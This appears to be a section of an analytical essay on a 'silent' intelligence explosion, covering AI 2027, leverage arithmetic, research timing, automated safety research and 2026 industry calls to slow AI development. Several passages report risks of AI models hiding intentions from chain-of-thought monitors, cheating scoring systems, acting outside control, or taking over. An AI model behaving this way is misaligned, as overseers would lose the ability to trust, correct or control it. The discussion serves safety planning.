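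Attention to automated AI research depends greatly on where people work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is almost certainly higher than in the whole field, because the team recruited partly by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". The interviewees' accounts of their workplaces are more useful. Every interviewee at a leading AI company said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, often with encouragement from their superiors. But a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about it, and another interviewee said that academics who raised it risked looking like crackpots. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies were mainly interested in applications that make money.

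The silent path could therefore get too much attention in a few offices in San Francisco and too little in most universities and ministries. Looking only at the average level of attention would hide both problems.

Funding would be a better measure of attention than opinions, but it is hard to assign to a path. Funders usually describe grants by subject, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) or governance. A good method for reading a model's intentions would be useful whether or not the economy had changed first. To measure excess attention, someone would have to read the proposals and judge what kind of world each applicant assumes.

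Forethought says that, with some exceptions, many people who plan for AI seem anchored to received wisdom that emphasises only the fastest and most decisive changes, while others, perhaps in reaction, dismiss rapid change altogether. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further in one respect. It rules out business as usual entirely, on the grounds that existing AI is already capable enough to transform society as it spreads.

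### The most famous scenario

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is the obvious case for testing whether an easily pictured path draws attention. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and about a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks. It draws on some 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project aimed for accuracy but warned that its forecast was much less well grounded after 2026, and compared the task to predicting the course of a third world war.

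The story has a secret part and a very public part.

| Date in the story | Inside OpenBrain | In the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI has sped up the search for better algorithms since early in the year | The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, stocks have risen 30 per cent in a year, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January to March 2027 | A new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor quadruples it | Only a small circle, including a few dozen officials and Chinese spies, knows what the new model can do |
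| June and July 2027 | Algorithms improve about ten times as fast as they would without AI | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a cheaper model, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers |
| September and October 2027 | Progress is about 50 times as fast | A leaked memo causes an uproar, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem |

In the version of AI 2027 where OpenBrain does not slow down, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By then AI has been front-page news for months. The explosion is silent only in that most people did not know how fast it was moving, and that was because of secrecy, which could occur on any path.

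The silent path is defined by how little AI has changed society before superintelligence arrives, and by that measure the story is closer to silent than the protests in it suggest. OpenBrain's cheap model goes on sale only five months before superintelligence. In that time, the share of organisations using AI effectively would rise from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent on the faster of the two adoption curves used earlier. The same kinds of people also remain in charge. The President listens to advisers, Congress sends subpoenas, *The New York Times* publishes a leak, and the Pentagon struggles with its own purchasing rules. These are the institutions of 2025 under great strain, which fits Forethought's claim about what is easy to picture.

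MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on the website of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts that real events will be more chaotic than the scenario, with more AI agents acting outside anyone's control, worse security, and more anger and confusion over whether AI systems are persons. It also objects to combining OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others into a single company, though it finds the choice understandable because one leading company is much easier to follow than five.

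Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points to a related problem later in the story in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending, a hostile superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are, although the world is supposed to have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argues, the second strongest can put air filters and sensors into buildings.

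Buterin roughly estimates that better air could cut disease transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading. A weapon designed by a superintelligence might be much worse, but Buterin argues that attackers would be strongly deterred if their attack were very likely to fail at least in part.

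His objection shows how a story can transform one actor while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. But it is mostly about the years after superintelligence, so it does not show that society would have changed beforehand.

Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, answered in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the defences stay weak because the most capable AI systems are all on the same side by that stage. People who want protection would have to get it from the systems that threaten them. He also feared that friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters less if both attackers and defenders need years to build physical infrastructure. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged.

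The unchanged defences may therefore follow from an argument about power. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point about simplicity. He said that the authors were under pressure "to keep things simple and wordcount low" and that real events would probably be messier. He then challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the protective tools and when.

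That trouble could have two causes. Perhaps nobody would build the tools in time, in which case the writer's difficulty reflects a real obstacle. Or perhaps the better-defended world is just harder to write about, because it depends on thousands of people doing unremarkable things, such as installing filters, that a short story about one company can leave out. Until someone knows which cause is responsible, difficulty in writing a scenario is poor evidence against it.

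### Other reasons to look at this path

High stakes could explain the attention even if nobody found the silent path especially easy to imagine. Someone might give it only a 20 per cent chance but think a day's work would matter four times as much there as elsewhere. It would then make sense to spend as much time on it as on all the other possibilities combined. The interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues mostly gave reasons of this kind. In 18 of the 25 interviews, people said that automating AI research would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 they feared that society could not adapt fast enough. They might not have noticed any effect of imagination, since people rarely notice why one future comes to mind before another. But their reasons are good enough to explain much of their concern.

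The subject's history also makes the path easier to picture. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, Vinge wrote about it in 1993, and Yudkowsky and Hanson debated sudden takeoff in 2008, all without an AI-driven economy to study. They could reason about a machine that designs better machines, but a serious account of AI in ordinary offices would have needed facts that did not yet exist. Later researchers inherited their questions and vocabulary but lost some of the detail, including Vinge's expectation that automation would visibly replace skilled workers first.

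The third explanation is the evidence, which has become much stronger. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. In April 2026, the company reported that a group of AI agents had studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computation. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, these results could lead someone without a vivid imagination to worry about automated research.

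The same evidence may have helped *AI 2027* keep its readers. In the story, OpenBrain's best model can double the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about a doubling, although it covered overall model improvement rather than algorithmic progress alone. In its later essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says it expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. That forecast is a reason to study an intelligence explosion, but it does not settle whether society will be unchanged when one starts. If the loop takes 10 years to begin, today's institutions would be a bad guide to what society will look like by then.

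The timing of the attention helps a little to distinguish these explanations. Recent measurements cannot explain why people wrote about a sudden explosion in 1993 or 2008, so history, high stakes and perhaps how easy the scenario is to imagine must have mattered more then. Since 2024, all of these factors, including the measurements, have encouraged attention to the idea, and opinion surveys cannot separate their effects.

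An experiment like Carroll's might show whether people pay more attention to a path because it is easy to picture. Researchers could randomly assign AI planners to spend an afternoon writing a detailed account of the last year before AGI, either in a world much like today's or in one where AI has already replaced millions of workers. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each path and divide an imaginary budget among projects suited to them. If being easy to imagine matters as much as Forethought fears, the planners who wrote about the transformed world should give that path a much larger share of their budget than the other group does, even though they learned no new facts.

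## Whether the path deserves extra effort, and what preparing for it involves

Someone who thinks a silent intelligence explosion is unlikely could still have good reason to spend most of their time preparing for it. The decision depends on how likely the explosion is and on leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort would improve the outcome if it happens.

### Why leverage might be high

Forethought gives three reasons to expect high leverage on the silent path. Few people would be working on the problem, the stakes would be extreme, and the background would be fairly predictable, so a plan built around today's governments and companies would still make sense when needed. In a turbocharged economy, by contrast, millions of people who had lost their jobs would be pressing governments to act on AI, and one more researcher would add little to a very large effort.

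Forethought accepts that people who start work early on this path could have outsized influence because it is neglected, but it sees extra leverage on other paths too. For example, if AI agents start signing contracts in 2028, the first rules on who is liable for them could last for decades, and a handful of lawyers might write the first draft.

Forethought also thinks that people are often not well placed to help in a silent explosion. One likely reason is that a few companies would make most of the decisive choices, such as how to divide their chips, which tests to run and when to stop, so an outsider with an excellent plan could have nobody to give it to.

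The problem is also less neglected than it was when Forethought wrote in December 2025. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly asking for slower progress. Forethought does not think focusing on the silent path is clearly wrong, but it does not find the case for doing so very robust.

### How much leverage is enough

**This is an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities.** Let p be the chance that the silent path is the real one. A day's work designed for it achieves Lₛ on that path and nothing on any other. A day's work designed for the other paths achieves Lₒ on them and nothing on the silent one. The expected values are p × Lₛ and (1 − p) × Lₒ, so work on the silent path is the better choice when

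Lₛ ÷ Lₒ > (1 − p) ÷ p

If the silent path has a probability of 10 per cent, leverage on it has to be more than nine times as great. At 20 per cent it has to be more than four times as great, and at 50 per cent it only has to be greater.

Few preparations are so specialised, though. A method for checking whether an AI system is deceiving its developers would help whenever superintelligence arrived, including after a decade of economic upheaval. The last column of the table assumes that work designed for the silent path is half as useful on the other paths as work designed for those paths.

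| Chance of the silent path | Leverage needed if the work is useless elsewhere | Leverage needed if it is half as useful elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | Equal | Half |

Work that helps on every path can beat both kinds of specialised work. Suppose p is 20 per cent and leverage on the silent path is four times as great, so each kind of specialised work has an expected value of 0.8 (counting Lₒ as 1). A general project that is 60 per cent as good on each path as the work specialised for it has an expected value of 0.96. In this case, general work is the better choice if it is more than half as good as the specialised work on each path. If leverage on the silent path were twelve times as great, it would have to be more than 75 per cent as good.

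Some preparations for the silent path have a modest advantage because they could still be useful if an intelligence explosion happens later on one of the other paths. Preparations for a turbocharged economy keep less of their value if superintelligence comes first. For example, new liability rules for software agents would hardly matter if the agents became superintelligent before any court had applied them.

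### Working now or later

How much extra effort achieves depends partly on when people do the work. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares the reasons for acting early and late. The main reason to wait is that people see a distant danger less clearly than a close one. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have built another kind, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

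Other work is better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more work. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if people start sooner. An hour spent attracting others to the cause might produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Research can also have serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples seemed to cover only a couple of years.

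Ord therefore recommended a decade of setting direction and building up the field, followed by more research on specific dangers. He was writing when a survey of experts had put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent. The case for building up the field is weaker if AI arrives sooner, because a movement growing at 25 per cent a year takes about 21 years to grow a hundredfold and only triples in five. The difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful also matters less once researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they worry about.

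Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to prefer dangers that might come early. If AI arrives late, many people will have had time to work on its safety, and an extra year of work will add little to the total. If it arrives soon, only the people already working can help. He compared AI within 20 years (S) with AI 20 to 70 years away (L), and assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of a little extra work is proportional to one divided by that total. This gives

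value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = (p(S) ÷ p(L)) × (n(S) ÷ n(L)) × (r(L) ÷ r(S))

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is how much work the problem will get in all. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early AI was thought much less likely, but extra work on it still came out as about three times as valuable.

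A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, so both fields keep growing. It replaced the last two ratios with the amount of past work on L divided by the amount on S, for which the median estimate was 3. This reversed the result, giving 0.66. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two and recommended a portfolio covering both cases. The individual estimates also varied so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for each ratio and about 150 with the highest, so it is mainly useful for identifying which quantities to estimate.

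The same logarithmic rule can be applied to Forethought's paths. Suppose the silent path has probability p and receives a share x of all effort, and that it is as important and as hard to prepare for as the others. The next hour there is then worth p ÷ x, and the next hour elsewhere is worth (1 − p) ÷ (1 − x). The two are equal when x equals p, so a field that gives the silent path a 20 per cent chance should put 20 per cent of its effort there. If it already puts half its effort there, the next hour on the silent path is worth a quarter as much as an hour elsewhere. Half would be the right share if the stakes on the silent path were four times as high.

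Leverage therefore falls as more people act on it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against AI arriving early, when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and might even be betting on early arrival. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have any effect would keep about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

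Ord also describes how the world might differ if such AI came in 2035. The United States would be in its third presidential term from now, other companies might lead the industry after a crash, and unemployment might be in double digits. The silent path is attractive to planners because the world around it is predictable, but that predictability lasts only a few years.

### The advantage of being first

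Cotton-Barratt's argument about timing justifies extra effort on the silent path only if superintelligence is the first big change that AI brings. In a Forethought article, he, Vaintrob and Sourbut apply the argument to whichever transformation comes first. Only people living before the first transformation can shape it, whereas later people can work on later transformations. There will probably be more of them, they will see the problem more clearly, and they may have huge amounts of AI labour to help them.

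In a turbocharged economy, this is a reason to work on jobs, wealth and AI agents now, and to leave much of the work on superintelligence to people in the 2030s. On the silent path, it is a reason to work on superintelligence immediately. Someone who doesn't know which path will happen can't use the argument to choose which one to prepare for, but it is still a reason to do work that must begin early on any path.

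Forethought's suggestions for each path differ a good deal.

| Path | What to prepare | What to leave or drop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent path | Automated safety research and a coordinated slowdown | Most problems that come after superintelligence |
| Turbocharged economy | Technical and legal frameworks for AI agents of roughly human ability, a healthy balance of power, and governments that stay legitimate and relevant | Plans that assume today's groups will still be in charge |
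| Epistemics first | Ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust, and plans for cooperation on a larger scale than is possible today | Plans that depend on the way people now reach collective decisions |

The entry on today's groups is an inference from Forethought's description of the turbocharged economy. The others come more directly from its article.

### Getting AI to do the safety research

Automated safety research is the most natural preparation for a fast explosion, because a few hundred people cannot keep up with millions of AIs doing research. If a company had the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues, assigning 1 per cent of them to safety research would create a workforce of 200,000. The company's decision about how to divide its chips could therefore do more for safety research than years of recruiting people.

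Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that people could prepare by collecting records of good safety research, including working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, so that developers can train AI on them. They could also write tests that score this research automatically, build scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out a long task), and persuade company leaders in advance to reserve computing power.

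Safety research is harder to score than most AI research. A computer can't easily check whether a model will remain honest in situations nobody has tested. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin when AI is excellent at making AI more capable but still mediocre at safety research.

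Pachocki reports that one of the main tools for checking is also becoming less reliable: monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out as it reasons. OpenAI has tried to avoid training on the content of those steps so that a model has no incentive to hide its intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out. Pachocki hopes to combine this monitoring with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

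AI agents have already done some safety research, as in Anthropic's supervision experiment, but only after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring system. Preparing to automate safety research therefore means producing many more such problems, with scoring systems that a clever AI can't cheat.

### What cannot wait for superintelligence

If the silent path is real, it seems sensible to focus on aligning the first superintelligence, so that it reliably acts as people intend, and then let it handle everything else. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this plan. For example, they consider searching for new drugs by hand a poor use of effort if AI will soon do it far better. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

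Some problems will arrive too early for an aligned superintelligence to solve. A president or an AI company's chief executive might use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country before anyone builds superintelligence. Even an aligned superintelligence wouldn't help then, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since AI could take over more easily with help from powerful people.

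Other opportunities close early. Officials serve terms of several years, so the people in charge when an explosion begins will probably still be in charge when it ends. Treaties also take years to negotiate. In the earlier worked example, one and a half to two and a half years pass between fully automated AI research and far more capable AI, so a government that began to design a new institution at the start might still be debating it at the end.

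Agreements to share power are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources with a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. The guarantee might appeal to both the United States and China. If the value of resources rises with their square root, for example, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 45 per cent as much as everything, while the gamble is worth only 20 per cent. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share.

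Even an aligned superintelligence may be of little help to officials who can't use it. In 2025, civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing the rules and training staff in advance. They also suggest agreeing beforehand on a clear marker for the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too modest for people to agree that something serious was happening. Anthropic was at 26 per cent in August 2026 by the measure Chan and colleagues reported, although a share of completed work is not quite the same as a share of labour.

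Leaving later problems to superintelligence is reasonable for technical questions that can wait a few years, but it is a bad plan for deciding who controls the superintelligence and how others can hold them accountable.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stood on slowing down

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time during the part of the explosion when each month matters most. If progress were running at ten times today's pace, a one-month pause would delay as much progress as a ten-month pause would today. A long slowdown could also give AI time to visibly change society before superintelligence arrives. In the earlier model of adoption, extending the period from 17 months to five years more than triples the share of organisations using AI effectively on either curve.

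In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow down work on the most advanced AI, or to halt it for a time. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

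Verifying a pause is the hardest part, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other purposes. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic pointed out that past arms control systems took decades to build. It thought one company pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, and would mostly change who was in front.

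Support then spread quickly inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Employees have leverage because companies still need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested that AI researchers form a union that could refuse to work for companies that crossed certain lines, and warned that most of this influence would disappear once AI could do their jobs.

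In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. But he also thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. Kahn called this argument circular, but the dilemma is real, since a company that stops too early may lack the tools to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers who have not stopped.

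A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and that "Progress will still seem fast". On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

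The agreement met obstacles almost immediately. Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and Amodei wanted a government waiver before they coordinated. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI and citing their public statements as evidence, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists further obstacles, including competition with China, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work.

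Amodei's follow-up essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the proposal most directly aimed at a software explosion. But Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

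Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord also said that a US-China treaty on superintelligence was possible.

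By early December, the two companies agreed on the danger but had no shared limit. Kaplan wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He welcomed OpenAI's proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss but saw three drawbacks to it. A limit on one measure is also easy to get around. When OpenAI cut the chips for its Astra-class experiments in August, researchers made up for most of the drop by moving to other models.

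### Leaving the path by speeding up other uses of AI

If the silent path is unusually dangerous, people could try to make it less likely. Forethought suggests speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence but would help people deal with it, such as tools for negotiation. This effort makes sense only if the silent path is fairly likely but not inevitable.

The uses of AI that Forethought considers most promising include better forecasting and fact-checking, which would help people anticipate problems, and automated negotiation and treaty verification, which would help them act together. For example, an AI arms inspector could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether a banned training run was under way, which might remove one of the main obstacles to a pause. Other tools would address particular dangers, for instance by protecting AI models from theft or detecting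 a new virus early.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the article, think outside effort might bring a tool forward by only weeks or months if customers are already eager to pay for it, but by many months or even years if it is less profitable or harder to imagine. They do not claim that anyone could bring a major use forward by decades. They thought that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make this work their focus in 2025, and that more than half might eventually do so.

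A head start of a few months could matter if it means a tool is ready before the explosion begins. If the explosion begins in June, a verification system that works in March is far more valuable than one that works in September. But a head start does little for tools that spread slowly. In the earlier adoption model, beginning a year sooner raises the share of organisations using AI effectively at the end of the 17 months from 9 to 13 per cent on the slower curve, and from 30 to 64 per cent on the faster one. The plan works best for tools that spread by themselves or need very few users, such as the arms inspector.

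One objection is that useful AI products bring money and attention to the companies building superintelligence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, reply that a negotiation tool is far from core AI research. It might add to excitement about AI and attract investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so they expect a very small net effect. They concede that automating research in one field could help automate it in another, and would count that as a drawback.

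Their reply is convincing for small, specialised tools, but less so for a programme large enough to take the whole world off the silent path. A foundation that paid for better forecasts at ten ministries would add almost nothing to AI companies' income. If it somehow got half of all firms to reorganise around AI two years early, the extra income could pay for the training runs that people worry about. Making society more familiar with AI could therefore shorten the time it has to prepare.

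The effort could also achieve little, because a company might have built the same tool a year later anyway, or a new model might make the tool unnecessary, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend tools that the market neglects and work that will stay useful when models change, such as good datasets. They prefer speeding up good uses of AI to slowing down bad ones because one group can speed up a good use without anyone's permission. However, a small group could use better coordination tools to take power and keep it.

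MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a stranger way to make the explosion less abrupt, which is to start it earlier. If researchers find more of the possible software improvements now, fewer will remain for automated researchers to find all at once later. The peak rate of progress would be lower and the explosion would last longer. But it would also begin while institutions were less prepared, and anyone who misjudged how many improvements were left would have brought the danger closer without making the explosion less abrupt.

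All of these plans assume that people can influence which abilities arrive first. The technology itself probably determines some of the order, because AI is easiest to train on tasks that a computer can check, but companies also choose what to work on. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but does not prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. The people who run AI companies therefore seem most able to change the order, and in 2026 they were choosing to bring automated AI research forward.
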